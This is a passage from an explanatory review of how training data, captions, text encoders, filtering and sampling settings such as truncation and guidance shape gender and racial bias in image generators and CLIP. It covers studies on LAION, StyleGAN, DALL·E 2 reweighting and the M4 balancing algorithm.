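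Some of the remainder may come from how people run the model. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling settings alone can raise or lower a trained model's bias. The text encoder is another possible source. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on unpublished data, so counting images in LAION can't show what associations the encoder already had.

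*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) provides some evidence that a text encoder can skew a model's outputs. The researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic images, with equal numbers of men and women among the nurses and among the philosophers, but gave it biased representations of the prompts. The model still drew more female than male nurses and more male than female philosophers, a skew that the numbers of men and women in the training images can't explain. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and the labellers could agree on the gender of just 109 of 170 nurses.

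Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided both captions and text encoders by training models that generate images without a prompt. They used datasets of already labelled images, such as CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the proportions in the generated images differed from those in CelebA by as little as 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, the smallest average difference was 3.25 points. Many images are close to the classifier's cut-off for such an attribute, so a slight change in appearance can change the label. These results suggest that a diffusion model can reproduce the proportions of its data quite closely, and that some apparent amplification is a measurement effect.

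The evidence from LAION itself is less consistent. Friedrich and colleagues chose training images by their similarity to the prompt instead of searching captions, and reported amplification. Caption searches miss relevant images whose captions don't name the occupation, while similarity searches depend on a model that has its own biases. Roos and colleagues add that many claims of amplification are made without examining training data. A comparison with employment statistics can show that the engineers a model depicts are more often male than real engineers, but not whether the model amplified the imbalance in its training data or reproduced it.

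### What captions mean for rebalancing

Captions also affect whether new data will help. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of engineers, half of them with captions that indicate gender. With the percentages above, women appear in 200 of the 500 images with gendered captions and 50 of the 500 with neutral ones. Adding 500 images captioned "female engineer" raises women's share of all the engineers from 25% to 50%. But women are still only 10% of the engineers with neutral captions, so a model that copied the data exactly would still draw 10% women for "an engineer".

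Removing the gender words from the original captions would raise that figure from 10% to 25% without adding any images, and removing them after adding the 500 women would raise it to 50%. Real models carry over some of what they learn from one caption to another, so the added images would probably have some effect even with the word "female" in their captions. However, removing gender words leaves the model with fewer examples from which to learn what "female engineer" means.

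Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. BiasIG's advice to collect more diverse data when a group is scarce omits this step. If the new captions always mention the group, a developer could follow that advice and barely change the model's default output.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Seshadri and colleagues examined 62 occupations, using a sample of a few hundred images for each. A fuller account required labeling everyone in the dataset, which Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M with a series of automatic tools.

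Girrbach and colleagues first ran an object detector, which drew about 277 million boxes around people. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels become unreliable at that size, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. Three vision-language models then labelled gender in a sample of 3 million boxes. They selected 100,000 of these boxes on which the models agreed, and used most of them to train a faster classifier for the whole dataset. They built the classifier for race or ethnicity in a similar way, starting from captions with words related to each group.

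On held-out examples, the gender classifier was 97.2% accurate and the race classifier 87.4%. The labels used as correct answers in these tests came from the same three models, so the checks by people are more informative. One person reviewed the boxes in 200 images and found no errors in 82.5% of them. In the 648 images that two people labelled for gender and race, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender where people saw too little to tell, in some cases based on clothing. This could exaggerate associations in the data. For example, if the classifier labels a half-hidden figure in a hard hat as a man, the count of men on building sites goes up even if the figure is a woman.

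The resulting group shares, also given in the first section, are 42% men, 35% women and about 28% White people. The last figure understates the share of White people because the classifier found no clear indication of race in more than half of the boxes. Most people with a racial label are White.

A check of a newer dataset gave similar results. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the 2024 release of LAION-5B, the larger collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. Fewer than half of the links still worked, and the images contained 79,902 usable faces. White people made up 50–60% of them. The gender estimates varied more. The FairFace classifier labelled 57–61% of the faces as male, whereas another classifier, DeepFace, labelled more than 70%. The sampling error was only about half a percentage point, so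 the choice of classifier affected the estimates far more than the size of the sample did.

### Scarcity and association in one dataset

To look for associations, Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its usual share. The share was 57% higher than usual for men, 51% higher for Black people, and 206% higher, or about three times the usual level, for Middle Eastern people. It was 22% lower for both White and East Asian people.

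These percentages are relative changes, so they don't show which group appears most often. If White people usually outnumber Black people by four to one, a 22% fall for White people and a 51% rise for Black people reduce the ratio to about two to one. A model that copied these proportions would draw more White than Black people for both crime-related and ordinary prompts, while still associating Black people with crime. Dataset 3 in the first section combined scarcity and association in the same way, and BiasIG's formula can misclassify that combination as scarcity alone.

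The crime figures measure how often a group appears in images captioned with words on the crime list, not how often the images portray its members as criminals. A caption describes the whole picture, so "arrest" might accompany a photograph of a police officer. The list also includes "battery", "suspect" and "warrant", which have other meanings. The distinction may matter less for a text-to-image model, since it learns from the pairing of words and pictures regardless of why they were paired.

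Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found both problems in LAION-5B. Besides finding skewed shares, they measured associations between gender and facial expression on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means the strongest overlap the group sizes allow. The association between men and anger was 0.42. If 60% of all faces are male, about 77% of the angry faces are too. However, the tool that labelled expressions was only 66% accurate on its own test set, and it might label men's faces as angry more readily than women's.

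### Predicting a model's bias from the data

Girrbach and colleagues had labelled the whole dataset, so they could test whether its associations carry over to models. They started with 3,710 words for roles and qualities, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and used those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

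They then measured the models' bias for the same words. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated images from the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, aiming for 100 images per word that each showed one person of identifiable gender, and calculated the share of images showing women. CLIP doesn't generate images, so they measured whether its representation of each word was closer to pictures of women or of men.

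If the data determine the model's bias, words with a higher share of women in the training images should also have a higher share in the output. Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship and calculated R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line explains. For one CLIP model, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures of men and women they used, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. For the two Stable Diffusion models, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Results for eleven other CLIP models were similar.

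The relationship is strong for such a simple predictor. A model's bias for a word is clearly related to who appears with that word in web data. The test covers thousands of words, while earlier work covered dozens of occupations.

### What "60–70%" means

Girrbach and colleagues report that a linear fit on co-occurrences in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias. The conference abstract uses "linearly explained" instead of "predicts", and "explained" is easier to misread as a causal claim. They didn't change the data in this test, so it can't show that rebalancing LAION would remove 60–70% of the bias.

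Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a plausible alternative explanation for at least part of the correlation. The encoder was trained on a different dataset that probably contains many of the same stereotypes. Even if the bias came entirely from the encoder, it might still correlate with LAION, because collections of web images tend to resemble one another. Girrbach and colleagues found much the same mix of genders and races in CC12M, a separate dataset of captioned web images, as in LAION. They also compared Stable Diffusion's outputs with LAION-400M, although the model's training data came from parts of LAION-5B.

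R² also doesn't measure amplification, because it is high whenever the model's percentages rise roughly in a straight line with those in the training data, whatever the overall level of bias. Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three occupations, and 10%, 50% and 90% of the images a model generates. These points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, yet the model has doubled the skew of the first and third occupations. R² would also be 1 if the model's percentage of women were 20 points lower than the data's for every occupation.

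The most important limitation for choosing between remedies is that the predictor combines group share with association. Women's share of the images for "sailor" may be low because women are uncommon in the whole dataset, because they are uncommon among sailors, or both. The predictor would have the same value for "rich" in Datasets 1 and 2, although the causes differ. Across many words, R² mainly reflects association, since women's overall share of the dataset is the same for every word and can't explain differences between words. The test is therefore good evidence that models pick up associations, but weak evidence about how much harm scarcity does.

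The remaining 30–40% need not be amplification either. Girrbach and colleagues mention indirect co-occurrence, where a word acquires a gender association from other words that often appear with it. Something similar happens with features in images. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found that classifiers still amplified gender bias after the researchers had balanced gender for each label, and pointed to unlabelled features such as children, who appeared more often with women. The relationship may also be curved, but curved fits raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so curvature can't explain much of the remainder.

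Mismatched captions may also account for some of the remainder. Girrbach and colleagues used all the captions that contained a word, including those that mention gender, much as Seshadri and colleagues did in their first comparison. The prompts for Stable Diffusion, however, were gender-neutral. If captions mention women more often in some roles than in others, the predictor will be too high for those roles, and R² will be lower than with neutral captions alone. Repeating the test without the gendered captions would check this and take little work, because the labels already exist.

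The training data can also predict a model's associations well across thousands of words but poorly within a particular set of them. Every crime word except "felony" leaned towards men in both LAION-400M and CLIP. But the strength of a crime word's male association in the data only weakly predicted its strength in the model. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the weak fit to the small number of words.

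### Why the test failed for race

The same test was inconclusive for race because of the low counts mentioned in the first section. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the people in a dataset. If a word has 100 usable images, we would expect two of them to show that group. If the group were twice as common with that word, we would expect four, but chance could easily produce that difference. For a group with a 40% share, the same doubling would raise the expected count from 40 to 80, which would be easy to detect.

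Besides causing bias, scarcity can therefore hide an association from anyone looking for it. Pooling words helps, and it let Girrbach and colleagues measure racial associations for 63 crime words together. But pooling gives only an average, which doesn't show which words the model has learned to connect with a group. The researchers suggest studying race in controlled experiments with rebalanced data instead.

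### Tracing bias to particular images

Co-occurrence counts treat all images with a given caption word alike. Data attribution is more specific because it estimates how much each training example influenced a particular output. The most direct way is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see what changes, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that training a generative model just for attribution may take too much compute.

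*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) used attribution to reduce social bias in word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that represents words as numbers. The researchers estimated which training examples had most increased or reduced the embeddings' bias. Undoing the effect of the examples that increased bias, or reinforcing the effect of those that reduced it, lowered the measured bias and in some cases removed it. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers intervened on the examples they had identified.

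Image models are much larger, but attribution has become faster. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a search system to imitate a slow attribution method, and it can find influential LAION images for a Stable Diffusion output in a few seconds. They designed it for attribution in general, and it might be of limited use for diagnosing a biased default, since a picture of a male engineer would probably lead back to other pictures of male engineers. The list would show which images influenced the output, but not whether the training data had too few pictures of female engineers.

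Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, addressed the question more directly by attributing the diversity of a model's whole output to individual data contributors. They trained a model on photographs of 50 celebrities and sorted the generated faces into 20 clusters by appearance. Their measure of diversity was highest when the faces were spread evenly across the clusters. Each celebrity's score was a Shapley value, the average change in diversity from adding that person's photographs to different combinations of the others. To reduce the computation, they retrained a smaller copy of the model on each combination for about 23 minutes.

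The celebrities with the highest scores tended to come from the less common clusters. When Lin and colleagues removed the top 40% of celebrities and retrained the full model, diversity fell by 7.8%. When they kept only the top 60%, diversity rose by 20%, even though the model was trained on fewer people. Both results fit the scarcity explanation, because photographs from a rare group should add more to diversity than additional photographs from a common one.

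The scores were much less reliable for predicting the effect of arbitrary changes to the data. Lin and colleagues retrained the model on random halves of the celebrities and compared its diversity with what the scores predicted. The rank correlation was only 0.26, and most of the other attribution methods they tried had correlations close to zero or negative. The model worked without prompts, so the experiment concerned only group shares. To trace an association in the same way, researchers would have to score each set of images by how much it changes the difference between the outputs for two prompts, such as "an engineer" and "a nurse", and retrain a text-to-image model for every combination of sets they test.

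## Face generators and DALL·E 2: what happens when group shares change

The comparisons with LAION left the training data unchanged, so they can't show what a model would draw if the data were different. Testing that requires changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. Researchers at UC Berkeley did this with a face generator in 2022. The same year, OpenAI described what happened when it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, its image generator at the time. Diffusion models have since largely replaced that kind of face generator, and OpenAI has replaced DALL·E 2, but both cases are still useful because the researchers knew what had changed in the data.

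### Three mixtures of faces

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) used StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN2-ADA takes no prompt, so the experiment tests group shares but can't test associations between groups and contexts.

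The researchers drew three training sets of 12,000 photographs from the FairFace dataset. One was 80% Black and 20% white, one was half and half, and one was 20% Black and 80% white. They trained a model on each set with the same settings. Crowd workers then labelled 1,000 generated faces per model, and the researchers compared the numbers of Black and white faces, leaving out those labelled as another race or as unclear.

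For all three models, the training share fell within the 95% confidence interval of the output share. With about 1,000 faces, that interval extends roughly 2.5 percentage points on either side of 80%, so the test could have missed a small drift but not a large one. Only the mixture of faces differed between the models, so it must have caused the change in the output. This also shows that group balancing can work, at least for a model without prompts.

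A comparison with FFHQ, a popular dataset of 70,000 Flickr faces, suggests that a group's share of the training data matters here and its absolute count does not. From a sample of 1,000 images, Maluleke and colleagues estimated that FFHQ is 69% white and 4% Black, which implies about 2,800 Black faces. The smallest Black group in their own training sets was similar in size, at 2,400. Yet Black people made up about 4% of the output after training on FFHQ and about 20% after training on the set with 2,400 Black faces.

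### Truncation changes the shares without changing the model

People who use GANs often apply truncation, which improves image quality but reduces variety. StyleGAN converts its random input into an internal vector that determines the face. Truncation moves this vector towards the average of all such vectors, which makes odd or badly formed faces less common. A truncation level of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a level of 0 moves it all the way to the average.

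For the model trained on FFHQ, Black faces fell from 4% of the output without truncation to 0% at a truncation level of 0.5. The training data and the model's weights were the same in both cases, so the sampling procedure is a third possible cause of skewed output, alongside data scarcity and learned association.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the generator draws a member of B only when a normally distributed random number is above a threshold. If B's share is 4%, the threshold is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Truncation at 0.5 halves each number's distance from the mean, so only numbers that started more than 3.5 standard deviations above it still pass, and B's share falls to about 0.02%. A group with a 20% share would fall to about 5%. If the groups are equal in size, the threshold is at the mean, and truncation doesn't change their shares.

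Maluleke and colleagues generated 110,000 faces at eleven truncation levels and labelled them with a classifier. Truncation increased the share of white faces from the model trained on FFHQ and the share of Black faces from the model trained on mostly Black faces. They conclude that a well-balanced dataset can mitigate the problem.

They distinguish three kinds of bias:

- Data distribution bias is an imbalance in the training data that the model reproduces.
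- Symmetric algorithmic bias exaggerates an imbalance regardless of which group is larger. Truncation is their example.
- Asymmetric algorithmic bias affects groups unequally in a way that depends on which group it is, whether or not group size also plays a part.

Rebalancing the data should help with the first two but might not help with the third, because a group could still do worse in a perfectly balanced dataset.

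### Does a larger share improve image quality?

Maluleke and colleagues looked for asymmetric bias in image quality, but they summarize the result differently in the abstract and the introduction. According to the abstract, the best images of a race come from a model trained on data in which that race is well represented. In the introduction, they write that this holds for white faces, but that the quality of Black faces stays constant whatever the training mixture.

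The detailed results fit the abstract better. The researchers ranked 3,000 generated faces using 54,000 comparisons, in which crowd workers chose the image more likely to be fake. They counted how many of the top-ranked faces of each race came from each model, adjusting for how many faces of that race the model produced. If the training mixture didn't matter, each model would supply a third of those faces.

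| Top-ranked faces | From the 80% Black model | From the balanced model | From the 80% white model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 25 white faces | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Best 25 Black faces | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Best 500 white faces | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Best 500 Black faces | 35% | 33% | 32% |

A larger training share seems to have improved the best few faces of both races. Among the top 500 there is almost no difference, so the evidence doesn't support a broad improvement in quality.

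The crowd workers also preferred models trained on more white faces. They chose images from the 80% white model over images from the 80% Black model 53.9% of the time. But they also chose white faces over Black ones 55.2% of the time when they compared real photographs. The same preference among generated faces would be enough to give the 80% white model about 53.1% of the choices, because that model produces more white faces, and this is within the margin of error of the observed 53.9%. The preference may come from the workers or from differences in the original photographs, so it is weak evidence of a flaw in the generator.

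Newer research on diffusion models also suggests that group share is only one influence on quality. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified diffusion model mathematically and checked the predictions on small pictures of clothing. The order in which the model learned classes depended mainly on how varied each class was, and secondarily on its share of the data. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) examined models trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training image. Image quality fell substantially for several attributes that were relatively common in the data.

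### Guidance exaggerates associations

In CelebA experiments by Zhang and colleagues, diffusion models without extra steering also stayed close to their training shares, and the share of male faces was among those that barely changed. The shifts were larger for BigGAN, a GAN with similar image quality, and for a smaller diffusion model. Some other GANs may therefore preserve training shares less well than StyleGAN2-ADA.

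But most text-to-image models use guidance, which also trades variety for quality. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. The guidance scale, w, controls the amount of exaggeration, and at w = 1 there is none. Maluleke and colleagues asked whether guidance would favour the larger group as truncation does.

Guidance appears to favour the majority group in some cases but not in others. In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers with Stable Diffusion at five guidance scales. Lowering the scale reduced the majority gender's share, but the pictures also matched the prompts less well. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found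 many cases in which guidance did not favour the majority.

The mathematics of guidance explains why. In the ideal case, guidance makes an image more likely according to how strongly it suggests the prompt. Let r be the ratio of A to B for a prompt without guidance, and r<sub>0</sub> the ratio when the model has no prompt at all. If group is the only thing that varies between images, the ratio under guidance is

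$$r_w = r_0 \left(\frac{r}{r_0}\right)^{w}$$

Guidance therefore moves a group's share away from what it would be without a prompt. The table applies this formula to the three hypothetical datasets from the first section, assuming the unguided model copies its data exactly.

| | A's share, rich / poor, w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 (scarcity) | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
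| Dataset 2 (association) | 80% / 20% | 94% / 6% | 98% / 2% |
| Dataset 3 (both) | 95% / 65% | 99% / 46% | >99% / 29% |

Guidance does not change pure scarcity, but it exaggerates associations. In Dataset 3, it turns A from the majority among the poor into the minority, because A's 65% share of that group is below its overall share of 80%. With a reference of 50%, BiasIG's formula therefore indicates scarcity for Dataset 3 at w = 1 but a learned correlation at w = 2, even though the trained model is the same. Luo and colleagues ran SDXL and PixArt at guidance scales well above 1, which may have pushed the models' scores towards discrimination.

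Real models shift much less than the formula predicts, since images vary in many ways besides group and samplers only approximate the ideal distribution. The direction of the shift seems to match the prediction. Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the red share rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the output shares were about 2 points from the training shares. The gap widened as the guidance scale increased, with about two thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest scales. When they used a separate classifier to guide the same model, they could reverse the skew by training the classifier on data with the colours swapped.

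They also tested FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model, on 33 occupations. The share of women for an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance scales of 1 and 5. Guidance tended to raise the share of women in occupations where that share was already above about 63%, and to lower it in the others. The researchers infer that the model leans towards women when it has no prompt. When they adjusted the empty prompt towards men, the turning point moved to 50% and the average variation for an occupation fell to 8.4 points.

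They suggest that the lean towards women might be a by-product of rebalancing during training, though the developers haven't published the data. If so, balancing groups by adding pictures of women in other contexts could make female engineers rarer in the output. Suppose a model draws women for 30% of engineers without guidance. At w = 2, the formula gives 16% if half of the model's unprompted pictures show women, but only 10% if 63% do.

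Other sampling settings matter too. Roos and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps used to generate images of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the dominant gender's share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. The other gender's share varied about fourfold, between 1.3% and 5.1%. They argue that a very large number of steps most closely reveals what the model has learned, because it reduces numerical error. An audit should at least report its sampling settings, and preferably repeat the test at several guidance scales before attributing a skew to the data.

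Developers can also correct group shares during sampling. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) makes small adjustments during denoising to bring a batch of images closer to a chosen distribution, without retraining the model. These adjustments could offset a skew from either the data or the sampler, so a successful correction is weak evidence about the original cause.

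### How filtering changed DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after removing those that its classifiers flagged as violent or sexual. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an unexpected side effect of this filtering. To check the filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the full-data version generated more men than women, and the filtered-data version generated men almost exclusively.

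OpenAI measured the effect on the data by counting words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The classifiers were also deliberately strict. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate the content policy. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions sexualised images of women and possible bias in the filter.

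These average losses seem too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. If women were 20% of the CEOs in the original data and the filters removed images at the average rates, women's share would fall only to about 19%. The filters may have removed far more women from business images than from other images, or guidance may have exaggerated the change. OpenAI didn't publish counts of the generated CEOs, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

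### How OpenAI calculated the weights

To correct the filtered data, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. It drew equal numbers of images from the full and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from. The weight for an image x was

$$\text{weight}(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the full dataset, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

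OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two thirds cats and one third dogs. A classifier that could recognise only the animal would give a dog a 60% probability of coming from the full dataset, and a cat about 43%. The weights are 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats. Each remaining dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, and the weighted dataset is again half cats and half dogs.

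The classifier must not be too accurate. Every image in the filtered dataset also appears in the full one, so a classifier that perfectly predicted the filter's decisions would give all the remaining images the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad categories that the filter had made rarer, but not predict the filter's decision on each image.

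After reweighting, the frequency of one of the words "man" and "woman" rose by 1% and the other fell by 1%, so the gap between the two changes shrank from 8 points to 2. OpenAI lists the words in a different order from the earlier figures, so it isn't clear which one became more common. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights. The model's outputs then resembled the unfiltered model's much more closely on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias, although OpenAI gives no figures for this.

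This is a clear case of rebalancing reducing a bias caused by scarcity. OpenAI knew that its filter had removed more images of women than of men, and it had a model trained without the filter for comparison. It reduced the difference between the two models by weighting the remaining images to restore the original proportions. This didn't require labeling anyone's gender, because the weights depended on which kinds of image the filter had removed most often.

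However, OpenAI only wanted the filtered model to be no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already generated more images of male CEOs than of female CEOs. The weights restored both the group shares and the associations in the original data, whereas joint balancing would try to remove those associations. OpenAI treated bias in the original dataset as a separate and harder problem.

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (2024) refines the method by varying each image's weight with the amount of noise added to it in training, and reports better results on faces than with constant weights.

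Filters that don't target explicit content can also change group shares. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a common filter that uses CLIP to select images for a training set. The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and some of the groups it excluded more often were already underrepresented. A developer can check for such losses without publishing the dataset or training a model. For example, OpenAI's count of caption words took only a few minutes on its computing cluster.

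## CLIP: what balancing the training data fixes and what it leaves

The weights OpenAI applied to DALL·E 2's training data restored the original data's associations along with its group shares. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether balancing the data can also remove associations. They used CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image but does not generate images.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training moves a picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A user can then classify a picture by giving CLIP several captions, such as "man" and "woman", and CLIP assigns each one a probability.

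Results on CLIP matter for image generation because some generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. Girrbach and colleagues also found that co-occurrences in web data predict gender bias about equally well in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

This evidence is still indirect, because CLIP only evaluates existing pictures, whereas a generator determines who appears in new ones. Even with a perfectly neutral text encoder, a generator could learn from its own training images that engineers are usually men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who ran the CLIP experiments, list their focus on CLIP-style models as a limitation. They chose these models partly because generators are harder to analyse.

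### Weights that remove a correlation

To make group and context independent, a developer can give each training image the weight

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{context})\,P(\text{group})}{P(\text{context},\, \text{group})}$$

which Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use to define joint balancing. The numerator is the share that a combination would have if group and context were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Combinations that are more common than independence predicts therefore get a weight below 1.

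In Dataset 2 from the first section, half the images show rich people and half show members of A, so if wealth and group were independent, a quarter of the images would show rich members of A. The actual share is 40%, so each of these images gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. Rich members of B appear in 10% of the images, so theirs get a weight of 2.5. For poor people the weights are swapped, with 2.5 for members of A and 0.625 for members of B. Each of the four combinations then counts as 500 images, and a model that copied the weighted data would draw members of A half the time for both prompts. Group balancing would change nothing, because each group already has 1,000 images.

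Under BiasIG's rule, the remedy for Dataset 2 is disentanglement, but rebalancing is enough here. The formula has the opposite limitation to group balancing, since it does not correct scarcity. The table shows A's share of the rich and the poor after each treatment.

| | No balancing | Group balancing | Joint balancing formula | Formula plus equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% |
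| Dataset 2 | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Dataset 3 | 95% / 65% | 83% / 32% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% |

In Dataset 3, the formula gives rich members of B a weight of 4 and leaves A with 80% of both the rich and the poor. Also making the groups equal in size raises that weight to 10.

### How M4 balances web data

Web datasets contain many occupations and groups, and one image can belong to several categories at once. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. It looks for a weight q for every image–caption pair that satisfies two conditions:

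$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

As in the first section, s<sub>k</sub> records whether a pair shows group k, π<sub>k</sub> is the group's target share, and y<sub>r</sub> records whether the pair shows role r. The left condition brings the group's share of all the data close to its target. The right condition does the same within each role so that, for instance, women's share of the engineers matches their share of everyone else. The tolerances ε<sub>R</sub> and ε<sub>D</sub> are small. M4 keeps the weights as even as possible and penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because sometimes no set of weights meets every condition.

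In the CLIP experiments, each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 that determines its chance of staying in the dataset. Applied to Dataset 2, this method would keep all the images of the two rarer combinations and a quarter of the others, for a total of 800 out of 2,000. With WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images, the researchers could keep about 90% of the data, presumably because many web images don't show a person in a recognisable occupation.

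M4 needs labels for gender and occupation. The researchers obtained one set from the images with a classifier and another by searching the captions for words. They kept the two sets separate because merging them can hide the correlations in each. In the paper's small example of eight image–caption pairs, gender and occupation have a correlation of 0.58 in the image labels and −0.6 in the caption labels. If an attribute counts as present whenever it appears in either set, the correlation is exactly zero, and the data would look balanced.

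Separate labels could also help with the caption problem in LAION, where women were 25% of the engineers overall but 10% of those with gender-neutral captions. If a developer took 1,000 engineers in these proportions and balanced them by image label alone, keeping every woman and a random third of the men, women would be half of all the engineers but 25% of those with neutral captions. A model that copied this data would still mostly draw men for "an engineer". If the developer also required equal numbers of captions mentioning men and women, women would be half of the engineers with neutral captions too, as long as captions and images agreed about gender.

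### Defaults change quickly, associations slowly

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image–caption pairs each. They compared models trained on the original data, on data balanced for gender and occupation, and on data also balanced for proxies such as tools and briefcases.

To measure representation bias, the researchers ran each model on 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard dataset that mostly shows objects, and compared the probabilities it gave to the labels "man" and "woman". A model without a default gender should give the two labels equal probability on average. To measure association bias, they ran the models on photographs of men and women and compared how strongly each model linked the two groups with each occupation.

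Balancing reduced both biases. Simply training on more of the original data didn't reduce representation bias, and it made association bias worse.

The researchers also split training into two stages, one on original data and one on balanced data, and varied the stages' length and order. Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model had seen last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last.

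A developer with a finished model could therefore correct its default gender by fine-tuning briefly on balanced data, but weakening its associations would probably take much longer. The default could also return quickly if someone later fine-tuned the model on unbalanced data. The difference may arise because a default is a single overall skew, whereas associations involve many separate occupations. OpenAI's success in fine-tuning GLIDE on reweighted data is consistent with the result for defaults, though OpenAI didn't separate defaults from associations.

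The balanced and unbalanced models didn't differ significantly in how accurately they recognised men and women in labelled photographs, so the balanced models hadn't become less biased by losing the ability to tell the groups apart.

The clearest figures for association bias come from SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training objective. The researchers trained it on ten billion examples with and without balancing, then tested whether it matched a given occupation to a random picture of a man or one of a woman. On face photographs from the FairFace dataset, balancing reduced the gap between the two genders for the most biased occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. This means the model chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time without balancing and about 65% with it. The gap also fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points on another set of faces and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied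 photographs, but most of it remained on all three sets of images.

Balancing only gender and occupation might have worked better for SigLIP, because its balanced data also included proxies, which made association bias worse in the CLIP experiments. A comparison on census records also suggests balancing has limits. Balancing halved the gap between men and women in how often a classifier predicted a high income, from 18.6 to 9.1 points, but constraining the classifier during training reduced it to 1.0.

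### Why proxies help in one test and hurt in the other

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of male and female pilots, but pictures of machines usually include men. A model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a language model to list 42 objects that could connect gender with occupation in this way, including desks, microscopes, helmets, cars and vacuum cleaners. In the third version of the data, gender was uncorrelated with these objects as well as with occupations.

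Including proxies reduced representation bias further, particularly in models that used longer lists of numbers and trained on more data. This fits the way the researchers measured it, because the proxies are objects and many ImageNet pictures show objects. But including proxies made association bias worse than balancing gender and occupation alone. The researchers think the extra conditions competed with the original ones. If the available images can't satisfy every condition, reducing the correlation between gender and briefcases means that M4 leaves a slightly larger correlation between gender and occupation.

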